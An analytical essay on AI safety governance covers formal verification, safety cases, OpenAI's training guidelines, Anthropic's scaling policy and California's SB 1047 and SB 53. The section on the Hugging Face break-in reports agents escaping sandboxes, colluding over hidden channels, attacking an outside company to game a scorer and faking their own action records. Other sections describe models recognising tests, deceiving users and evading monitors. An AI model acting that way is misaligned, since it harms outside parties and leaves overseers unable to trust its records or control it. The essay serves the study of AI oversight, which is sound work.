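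Klein and colleagues write that the proof is "not an absolute guarantee". They assumed that the hardware, the assembly code, the start-up code and the compiler (the program that translates C into machine instructions) worked correctly. On some types of chip, the project no longer needs to assume that the compiler is correct. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proofs still assume, among other things, that nobody has tampered with the hardware and that no attached device overwrites the kernel's memory. The proof that secrets do not leak also does not cover timing, although an attacker can sometimes infer a secret from how long a computer takes to respond.

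Within those assumptions, the record is very good. seL4's *Fact Sheet* currently lists 1.3 million lines of proof and claims that nobody has found a violation of a verified property since 2009. Both claims come from the project itself, but its proofs are public, so a rival could check them.

Extending this to larger programs would be expensive. Trustworthy Systems has put the price of verified high-assurance software at $200 to $400 a line. At that rate, a system of 30 million lines, about the size of a mainstream operating-system kernel, would cost $6 billion to $12 billion. Even this is probably too low, since proofs get harder as the parts of a program interact more. A language model poses a different problem, because although the code that runs it may be fairly short, its behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, and nobody has a specification for those.

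### Objections and replies

#### Nobody can model society or the human body

The insulin example needed only a crude model of one patient. A general-purpose chatbot affects people's health, politics and work, and nobody has equations that describe all of these. Even perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough, because, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that cannot be deduced from physical laws.

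Proponents reply that the world model can include its own uncertainty. It can list everything a person might do instead of predicting what they will do, and the verifier can require safety in every case. This is sound, but probably too strict to be useful for a chatbot. Some reader could do harm with almost any answer, so a verifier that considered every possible reader would block nearly every answer.

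Proving an AI system safe is harder than predicting whether an attack will work, because a verifier has to bound the results of every plan the system might produce, not just one. An AI dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans reliably must be able to predict the world well, which implies that good world models are possible, but not that they would be good enough for verification.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that any approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that with theirs, those beliefs are at least written down for others to challenge. This seems right, and it is an advantage over an unexplained assurance from a company, but writing beliefs down does not make them more accurate.

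#### Nobody can define harm formally

People disagree about which outcomes are harmful, and a simple measure of harm can fail once an AI is optimized against it. For example, if a developer defines harm as "the user complains" and trains an AI to avoid it, the AI may learn to discourage complaints. A specification for a very capable system would have to be almost exactly right.

The usual reply is to start with narrow domains. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If "certain pathogens" means a list of known sequences, an engineer could write that specification now, but the list would not include a new, AI-designed pathogen. In the paper's more ambitious version, the verifier keeps the risk of any sequence below a cautious limit. That would require a model of how sequences cause disease, so the previous objection applies again.

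Another option is a conservative specification, one that rules out some harmless behaviour to be sure of ruling out the harmful kind. The insulin rule is an example. Such specifications work best where refusing to act does little harm. A DNA company can decline a doubtful order, but the controller of a power grid has to keep supply and demand balanced every second.

#### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Critics sometimes take this to mean that nobody can prove an AI safe.

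To see why the theorem holds, suppose an inspector program could always determine whether another program will delete your files. For any program *P*, we can write a new one that runs *P* in isolation, where it cannot touch your files, and then deletes them. The new program deletes your files if and only if *P* eventually stops. The inspector could therefore determine whether any program stops, but Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

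So a regulator cannot have a program that correctly classifies every AI system as safe or unsafe. But the theorem still allows someone to prove that a particular program is safe, as the seL4 team did. It also allows a checker that can return "not proved". A regulator could reject every system that gets this result, though that would mean rejecting some safe ones. Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal works this way, because the developer has to supply the proof and the hardware only checks it.

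Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, makes the much stronger claim that even if someone could build a safe system, nobody could prove it safe. He quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that such a proof is feasible for any system that could be built in practice and adds that a revision of physics might make a proof irrelevant. Dalrymple and colleagues answer the point about physics by having the specification confine the system to conditions where current theories are known to be accurate. Goertzel's doubt about feasibility is an intuition rather than a theorem, but it is harder to dismiss because nobody has yet proved that a system as complex as a frontier model has any comparable property.

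#### An attacker can go around the proof

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro propose devices that detect tampering and erase their own cryptographic keys, so that a thief gets nothing useful. They concede that an attacker with enough energy can probably destroy any device, and that self-erasing hardware gives attackers an easy way to shut it down. They want a proof that sensors would detect every physically possible attack, but list finding one as an open problem.

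Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Governable AI*, focus on an AI that attacks the controls placed on it. They assume the AI has unlimited intelligence and is trying to cause a catastrophe, and they put the controls on a separate device. In their example of a self-driving car, the AI can only send commands to a controller, which checks them against rules before anything reaches the brakes or steering and replaces any forbidden command with a safe one. People sign the rules cryptographically on offline terminals, so the AI cannot rewrite them without the key, and guessing a 256-bit key would take vastly longer than the Earth will last.

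This is a good defence against an AI that tries to escape by hacking software. But Wang and colleagues exclude attacks on hardware, and they assume that people can write rules that would keep society safe if fully enforced. They soften this assumption by letting people update the rules as new risks appear, but it still includes most of what critics say nobody can do. The cryptography also relies on mathematical problems that experts believe are hard but have not proved to be, and an AI of unlimited intelligence is the adversary most likely to find a shortcut to solving them.

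### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds high-risk research. David Dalrymple designed the programme. In a call for proposals, ARIA set out to develop "provable safety guarantees for transformative AI". Frontier AI would stay inside a secure facility and produce narrower systems, each with a proof of safety for its intended use. ARIA planned to give £18 million to one organisation to develop the machine learning this required.

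It cancelled that award in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that commercial models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have the necessary skills anyway. He had also thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win. The money went to software tools for writing and checking proofs.

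ARIA later dropped a planned round of funding for applications in physical systems. It had originally hoped to show that a "gatekeeper", which releases only verified outputs, was a safer way to offer powerful AI than an open-ended chatbot. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, it dropped the round because progress had disproved the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available.

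In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme plan of May 2026, Nora Ammann considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers "less likely" than before. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The programme ends in late 2027.

Results so far are modest. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and is now developing tools with industrial partners. In early December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page still listed the winners of the summer's cybersecurity call as to be announced. Another call was open for teams to build software with machine-checked proofs and let other specialists attack it. These projects are sensible, and verified software could well prevent serious attacks. But the programme has largely given up, at least for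 now, trying to show that deployment of the most powerful AI can be made conditional on a proof of safety.

### What AI-written proofs have changed

The shift towards tools has come partly because AI can now do much of the work that took the seL4 team years. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis certified in November 2026 could be checked without trusting the model that helped to produce it. The same is true of proofs about software, because a wrong proof fails the check. *Anthropic’s Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent* (Dina, 2026) reports on a London company with a tool that searches for proofs that software obeys its safety rules. The company has raised $2.2 million, which is more a sign of interest than evidence that the tool works at scale.

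Even AI may be unable to find some proofs. Ammann writes that there may be no practical way to find a direct proof that a neural network will keep a power grid stable. Her programme is looking instead at certificates, which are mathematical quantities whose behaviour guarantees the property of interest. *M* in the insulin example is a simple one. Finding such a quantity may take a lot of ingenuity, but checking that it never falls below its limit is comparatively easy. AI could search for the quantity, and a small, trusted program could check it.

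Making proofs easier to produce does not help anyone decide what to prove. An AI could correctly prove in seconds that an insulin pump that delivers no insulin never causes low blood glucose, but the patient would still die. Attempting a proof can reveal mistakes in a specification. The seL4 team made some 300 changes to its most abstract specification while proving the first stage, and about half of the changes at that stage related to bugs in the algorithms or the design. But a proof can only show that a system meets the specification somebody wrote. Ammann accepts this and expects people's trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proving. Part of her budget therefore goes to helping people audit them, and to the political question of whose view of acceptable risk they should express.

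### What a law requiring proofs would permit today

A law could require a machine-checked proof that an AI system would not cause serious harm before the system could be sold. An insulin pump with a verified dose limit might qualify, if the regulator accepted the proof's assumptions about patients. A DNA synthesiser that blocks a list of known dangerous sequences might also qualify. No general-purpose frontier model would, because nobody can yet write the model of the world or the formal specification of harm that the proof would need. The law would in effect ban chatbots and coding agents that are already on sale.

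A government could avoid this by letting developers choose what to prove, but they would naturally choose something easy. A company might prove that its servers admit only users with valid passwords. That would help stop thieves from copying the model, but it would not limit what the model tells a paying customer.

A more practical law would cover particular uses and let the regulator write the specification. A medicines agency could require a verified dose limit on every AI-controlled pump, and an energy regulator could require verified limits on any AI that operates a switch. Developers would not have to make the AI itself interpretable. The regulators would have to check the assumptions about patients and equipment and revise them after accidents, work such agencies already do.

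A safety proof alone would not control a model that someone runs on their own computer. Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal therefore needs hardware that runs only code with a proof, and today's AI chips will run a copied or open-weight model without one. Even if every new chip had a proof checker from next year, the old chips would keep working until they wore out or somebody collected them.

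## Safety cases as a condition for training and release

A developer who cannot prove that an AI system is safe can still argue that it is in a written document called a safety case. Britain requires safety cases for offshore platforms. In July 1988, explosions and fire killed 167 people on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended requiring operators to explain in writing how each platform could fail and why the remaining risk was acceptable. Britain made this law in 1992, and an operator there may not run an offshore platform until the regulator has accepted its safety case.

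*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) considers how to bring the method from such industries to frontier AI. A safety case argues only that a system is safe enough, so somebody first has to decide how much risk to accept. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers make the argument for development, including training, as well as for release.

### From claim to decision

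Suppose a developer wants to continue training a model that is good at finding security flaws. The developer uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and a grader rewards successful attempts. The model works in sandboxes, computing environments meant to be sealed off from the internet and from each other.

The developer starts with a claim precise enough to be wrong, for instance that the chance of the model breaking into an outside computer system during this run is below 1 in 1,000. Then comes the argument. A break-in can happen only if the model tries to leave its sandbox, succeeds, and escapes the notice of the monitors until it is too late. The developer collects evidence on each part (the figures here are invented):

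| Part of the argument | Evidence | Estimate | What rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model tries to get out | Earlier versions never tried in tests | 1 in 10 | That it behaves in training as it did in tests |
| It succeeds | Specialists attacked the sandbox for a month and fixed every gap they found | 1 in 20 | That the model is no better at this than the specialists |
| The monitors miss it | They caught 95 of 100 staged escapes | 1 in 20 | That a real escape would look like a staged one |

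Multiplying the estimates gives 1 in 4,000, which is within the claim.

A reviewer who did not write the case now looks for flaws in it. She can accept the 95 staged escapes as a measurement. But a model able to escape a well-built sandbox may also be able to hide, and if the monitors missed half of its real escapes, the total would be 1 in 400 and the claim would be false. No test can settle this, because nobody has a sample of real escapes by this model, so the reviewer has to use her judgement. Someone with authority then lets the run continue, stops it, or asks for better safeguards.

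Anthropic published sketches of safety cases in 2024. It considered a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety "probably infeasible", but thought a good safety case would ideally put a limit on the probability of catastrophe. It expected that a full case could easily run to hundreds of pages.

For years developers could argue that their models were too weak to do serious harm, which they could show just by testing what the models were able to do. Once a model is strong enough to do such harm, the developer has to argue that safeguards would stop it or that it would not try, and both are much harder to show. OpenAI reached this point in cybersecurity in August 2026, when it found early evidence that its Astra model might belong in the company's most severe risk category (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026).

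### OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI hopes this documentation will one day amount to a safety case, which it treats as an "aspirational north star". It doubts that anyone can soon match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity.

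The documentation has to cover how the developer trains, contains and monitors the model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes reviews of the training tasks to find those that reward cheating. Automated graders should not see the model's written reasoning, so that the model does not learn to hide its intentions in it. Teams should keep attacking the sandboxes with the company's own models, and should keep tamper-proof records of the actions of agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks. The monitoring should catch every known type of misbehaviour.

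A Chinese account, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, gives more detail on who would judge the safety case. A colleague outside the group that wrote it looks for flaws, estimates the risk independently and writes a dissent, which the training team has to answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. The leader responsible for the run answers for the safety case in performance reviews.

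If staff do not respond to a priority alert within a set time, the run stops automatically. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security hole, the company is supposed to pause every run that depends on that case. After a serious incident, researchers look for the cause in the training process, and the company publishes the findings and tells any outsiders affected.

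These rules are demanding by the industry's standards. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi thinks full implementation would put OpenAI "miles ahead of where we are today", though he would not count the result as a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would like more people, including board members and technical staff, to hold a veto. He also wants attempted misbehaviour to count as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it. This seems right, since a blocked attempt is evidence about the first row of the table above, and a developer who recorded only successful escapes would lose that evidence.

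The guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not release or internal use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company now uses safety cases, that a model needs a safety review before internal use and another before public release, and that this slows its releases. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, every research task in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. A central system can cut off a model within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it, and blocks models by default if the system itself fails.

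In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors to complement its safety cases, as thezvi describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Everyone with a veto still works for the company. One assessor, Apollo Research, will spend four months examining whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers, whether hard tests bring out such behaviour, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions weaken its conclusions. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but notes that it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

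### Westover's critique

Two weeks after those agreements, Alek Westover criticized the whole approach in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026), published on the AI Futures Project's blog. In the version Westover considers, a company must convince outside auditors before deploying a model that the model will neither cause harm nor escape human control. If the auditors are not convinced, the company must halt development until it has addressed their concerns.

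To separate the problems, Westover first imagines a magic box that always correctly indicates whether a given release would cause direct harm. He thinks it would be a mistake to slow development only when the box gives a warning. A company could keep a dangerous model locked away, but a foreign intelligence service could still steal the model or the recipe for making it. A rule that only blocks releases would not prevent that. It would also slow development late, which Westover compares to driving towards a cliff with a plan to stop near the edge, when the brakes may work less well than the driver expects.

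A rule that requires a company to halt whenever a model misbehaves could hide the danger, because it gives the company a reason to avoid releasing its models or running tests in which they might do something alarming. The public would then know less about what the models can do. Rivals also have little reason to believe a company that promises to stop later. Stopping now is a more credible signal to other companies and governments because it costs money.

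Westover's other main argument is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgement while under heavy pressure to let development continue. He expects companies to carry on much as before "but now with a stamp of approval". Vague standards would also let auditors favour one company over another.

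People with less stake in this dispute share part of the diagnosis. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs a research centre at Georgetown University, told an interviewer in September that there is no settled science of developing AI safely and that all the companies are improvising, according to WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026). There is also evidence of pressure to release models on schedule. Months before the summer's incidents, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring new models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly for the models to come out on time. The New York Times saw the messages, and DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* carries its report. OpenAI's spokesman told the Times that the company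 takes such concerns seriously but needs to move faster on security.

### How defenders can answer

Much of the critique applies only to a narrow kind of safety case. A regulator could require a safety case before training instead of before release, or make resistance to theft one of its claims. OpenAI's guidelines already require one before training, but they are weaker on theft because they mostly address models escaping.

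Defenders can also use Westover's second argument to support safety cases. If nobody can make a convincing safety case for a dangerous model, requiring one forbids the model until somebody can. This is in effect a pause that ends when the evidence improves instead of on an arbitrary date. Westover thinks a safety-case rule might sometimes hold companies back for too long. For now he prefers blunt limits, such as forbidding companies to use their newest models for AI research. These limits are easier to check, but they also stop harmless work.

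This answer works only if the reviewers are prepared to say no. In Britain, one safety case became the rubber stamp that Westover fears. In September 2006 a fire destroyed a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft, over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that it left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and that an independent adviser had gone along with this. Almost everyone involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had been flying for over thirty years. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, and he suggested calling them "risk cases" so that the people writing them would look for dangers instead of setting out to show that there were none.

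OpenAI's written dissent is a sensible precaution against the same mistake. The company has also shown that it can reject a model. In late September it dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which deceived users about its own actions more than its predecessor had and continued with tasks without asking permission. But this was not a severe test. The predecessor had been out for less than a month, and Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because users would not have liked the model. The decision would be harder if the model were excellent, a rival were about to release a better one, and the only objection were a reviewer's doubt about one row of a table.

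### The break-in at Hugging Face

Events in July 2026 tested an assumption that a safety case would have contained. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an AI has to use a known software flaw to retrieve a hidden string of text. It relied on sandboxes to keep the agents apart.

The sandboxes did not isolate the agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had discovered a way to communicate through a shared internal service. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company whose platform developers use to share models and data.

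Mistakes in the benchmark made some of the tasks impossible, and most of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had been given these tasks. Within hours they could produce the right answer to any task. They also concluded, wrongly, that the automated scorer would read their records and disqualify any agent that had not used the intended route. So hundreds of them worked on fooling the scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Their written reasoning shows that agents joined the attack although they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. Some deliberately gave up their own chance of success to gather information for the others.

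Some also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained faked entries, all small and easy to spot. This matters beyond the one incident because safety cases depend on such records as evidence.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. Greenblatt (2026) notes in a summary that they did not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective. He adds that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. The assumption that the agents were isolated had therefore been false for about two months before the attack, and the evidence was in OpenAI's systems.

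A safety case written in June might have caught this if a reviewer had asked for proof of isolation. It is much less likely that the case would have listed the danger that followed. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, has worked on AI risk for years. Even after the news broke, she assumed that a few agents had broken out separately and wanted to steal the answers, as Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, recalls. An argument that covers every hazard on a list can still fail through one that nobody thought to include. (Cotra also felt that the incident was more than halfway to an AI takeover, and expected agents to be capable of running a hidden operation inside an AI company within six months. That is her personal forecast, and some readers found the mechanism hard to see.)

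OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxes alone. It paused some training and extended its monitoring, which adds about 20% to the computing used by the activity it watches. When OpenAI replayed the July records through the new system, it raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents got out, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is encouraging, though engineers who know what an attack looked like should be able to build something that detects it. An incident in September was a fairer test. Containment failed again when a configuration error let a model in training reach the live internet, but the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

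It is unclear whether the changes dealt with the underlying cause. METR wants independent investigators to establish whether particular training runs taught the agents to behave like this, whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether the developer's remedies would work. It accepts that this could take weeks or months, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports.

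### Models that recognise tests

The agents in July knew that they were in an evaluation and thought a lot about who would mark it. Researchers had been measuring models' ability to recognize evaluations for over a year. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 transcripts and asked which came from tests and which from real use. If you pick one transcript of each kind at random, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and the human comparison group scored 92%.

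Later that year, Anthropic found that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested in about 13% of the conversations that an automated auditor staged. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of suspicion, it misbehaved more in some tests. Apollo Research and OpenAI used special training to cut covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% of test cases to 0.4%. But o3 also broke rules less when it suspected a test, so the researchers could not rule out that the training had partly taught it to spot tests.

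By February 2026, Apollo had declined to give a formal verdict on Claude Opus 4.6 because the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its alignment without much more work. The *International AI Safety Report* published that month also found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

As the section on aviation explained, *n* tests without a failure support a failure rate below 3/*n*. This bound is weaker if the model can recognise some of its tests. Suppose it recognises a fraction *r* of them and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves at a rate *p* in the other tests and in real use. The tester then sees misbehaviour at a rate of (1 − *r*)*p*, so *n* clean tests show only that *p* is below 3/((1 − *r*)*n*).

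If a model passes all 10,000 tests and never recognises that it is being tested, the upper limit on *p* is 3 in 10,000. The limit rises to 3 in 1,000 if the model recognises 90% of the tests, and to 3 in 100 if it recognises 99%. If it recognises them all, the tests put no limit on *p*. More tests of the same kind do not help much, because the tester does not know *r*, the share of tests the model recognises. The model's remarks give only a lower limit on *r*, since a model can recognise a test without saying so.

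Models do not always behave better when they recognise that they are being tested. In July, this recognition led agents to attack a company so that they would pass the test. So a tester cannot just assume that a model will behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests and add a safety margin.

OpenAI's guidelines require developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set levels above which a run may not proceed. This rule is reasonable as long as models write their suspicions down. That is another reason to keep graders from reading the models' reasoning, and so shaping it. Developers can also make tests from real work, or watch how a model behaves when used within the company. Evidence from internal use is the most convincing, but the company gets it only after it has begun to trust the model with real systems.

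### Anthropic's promise to pause

Even a good safety case has no effect unless someone stops when it fails. Anthropic made the best-known promise to do so in September 2023. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, it would pause training if its models became too capable for its safeguards, and wait until the safeguards caught up. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, and set security measures and limits on use for each.

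OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published policies of their own, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* identified conditions in all three for halting development. By 2025 Anthropic's policy also required something close to a safety case. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, before its models went beyond a certain level of ability in AI research, the company had to make an "affirmative case" that it had identified the main risks from models pursuing the wrong goals and reduced them to an acceptable level. But the companies could revise these policies whenever they liked.

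In version 3.0 of its safety policy, released in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. The company now commits to delaying development only if it both sees a significant risk of catastrophe and has a significant lead over its competitors. To replace the old promise, it said it would publish regular risk reports and a plan for improving safety.

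Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer stopped while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose the chance to do safety research on the most capable models. It also found that the science of testing was too immature to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that no company could implement the strongest security measures alone.

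Critics thought the company was dropping a promise just as it was about to become expensive to keep. Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, took the change as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He worried that, without thresholds, danger could grow gradually without ever triggering an alarm.

Anthropic's argument about competition has some merit, since a pause by only one of several similar companies might well achieve little. But if every developer adopts the new condition, three companies within a few months of each other will all continue, even if all three consider the risk unacceptable, because none has a significant lead. The promise to pause then no longer applies in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

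Around the beginning of December 2026, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that all developers should have to show adequate safeguards before their models cross each agreed capability threshold, so that the more careful companies would not fall behind. At the first threshold, developers would mainly have to show that they can still monitor what their models do. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the proposal leaves open how the thresholds would be enforced and what role governments would play.

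## American state laws: from reasonable assurance to disclosure and audit

In 2024 California's legislature tried to make promises like Anthropic's legally binding. Senate Bill 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophe or face a lawsuit from the state's attorney general. Lawmakers weakened its central test twice, but the governor still vetoed it. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that make developers publish safety plans and follow them, but none of these laws specifies how safe a model has to be.

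### What "reasonable assurance" required

SB 1047 applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million. It addressed "critical harms", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

An early version of the bill exempted developers from many of its duties if they could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Tests alone can rarely exclude that possibility, because a run of safe answers only puts an upper limit on the failure rate.

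By 5 June 2024 lawmakers had replaced the phrase with "reasonable assurance". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) specified that this "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Before training a non-exempt model, the developer had to write a safety protocol that gave reasonable assurance either that it would not produce a model with a hazardous capability or that its safeguards would be enough to prevent an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The protocol had to specify the tests and the passing results in advance. A hazardous capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had retrained the model to bring it out.

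The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also uses the phrase "reasonable assurance" when it licenses a reactor, but the commission itself decides whether the assurance is reasonable, drawing on its own engineers and decades of operating records. Under SB 1047, the developer would have made that judgment, and a senior executive would have certified compliance every year under penalty of perjury. Because there is no settled science of AI safety, an executive might well have hesitated to sign.

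### What "reasonable care" changed

Wiener amended the bill again in August. Calvin explains the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's co-sponsors. The amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" throughout with "reasonable care", meaning the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. They also removed the penalty of perjury and a planned state office for frontier models. Some of the changes came from Anthropic, according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*.

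The change from reasonable assurance to reasonable care meant that a court would examine the developer's conduct rather than whether the evidence justified confidence in the model. A developer who had worked hard but still had thin evidence could lose under the old standard, but win under the new one by showing that a sensible company would have done no more. thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047* stressed that the new standard did not require anyone to prove anything or prevent every harm.

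American judges sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. A person should take a precaution if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the amount by which it reduces the chance of harm, and *L* is the size of the harm. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million. Against $500 million of damage, the developer should adopt it if it cuts the chance of harm by more than 1 in 250. Against a weapon that would kill 10,000 people, with each life valued at $10 million (close to the figures American agencies use), the developer should adopt it if it cuts the chance by more than 1 in 50,000. Nobody can measure a change that small in the risk from a language model, so a court would probably fall back on what other companies do.

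The amended bill provided for this comparison. The final text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), lists "relevant but not conclusive" considerations, including whether the developer's protocol was worse than, similar to or better than those of companies with comparably powerful models. If all of those companies were careless, the comparison would help a careless defendant. But courts can find a whole industry's usual practice inadequate. In 1932 Hand held a tug company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs lacked working radios to pick up weather warnings, although few other tugs had them.

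Alongside the softer rule, the bill kept a ban on releasing a model "if there is an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The ban also covered most uses inside the company, apart from training and testing.

A less noticed amendment, which may have mattered more than the new wording, allowed the attorney general to seek civil penalties only for violations that had caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety. A poor safety plan alone would therefore have been unlikely to bring a penalty. The maximum for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or $10 million if the computing cost $100 million, and the maximum for later violations was 30%. The state could still ask a court to stop a developer before anyone was hurt, but Calvin notes that California judges grant such orders only against a threat of irreparable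 injury.

### The arguments and the veto

Wiener called the bill "light-touch" and argued that it matched safety commitments companies had already made voluntarily, as Fortune (2024) reported. OpenAI warned that it could drive businesses out of California, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, urged a veto to protect innovation. A company could have reason to object to a law requiring what it had already promised, because it can rewrite its own policy when the policy becomes inconvenient, as Anthropic later did, but would have needed the legislature to rewrite SB 1047.

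Developers of open-weight models objected more specifically that they would have to anticipate dangerous alterations they could neither see nor prevent, because under the August amendments someone who spent less than $10 million retraining a large model had no duties under the bill. Calvin replied that the original developer would be liable only if its model had materially helped, which excludes cases where the culprit could just as easily have started from scratch. That is partly fair, but an open-weight model is attractive to a culprit mainly because starting from scratch is so much harder, so the exclusion might rarely have applied to the best open-weight models.

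Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone used it in a risky setting. He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. In a statement from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, Calvin called the veto a gamble with public safety because catastrophic threats could appear quickly.

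Newsom had a point about small models, but it supports a broader bill at least as much as it supports having no bill. The size threshold was a rough guess at where the worst dangers would appear first, and the bill let a state agency revise the computing part of the threshold from 2027. A year later he signed a law with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Its main duties apply to even fewer companies, because they must also exceed a minimum revenue. He could reply that the new law is less likely to mislead people because it promises less.

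### SB 53: publish a plan and follow it

California's next attempt, SB 53, also came from Wiener. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect the following January. In *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*, Nolan (2025) describes the law's main features as public disclosure of safety protocols and protection for whistleblowers.

Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework that explains how it identifies and addresses catastrophic risks and protects its models from theft. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. When the developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

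Employees who work on these risks can report a serious danger to the authorities without retaliation, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, employees can sue if the company retaliates. For other violations, only the attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. An earlier draft allowed up to $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

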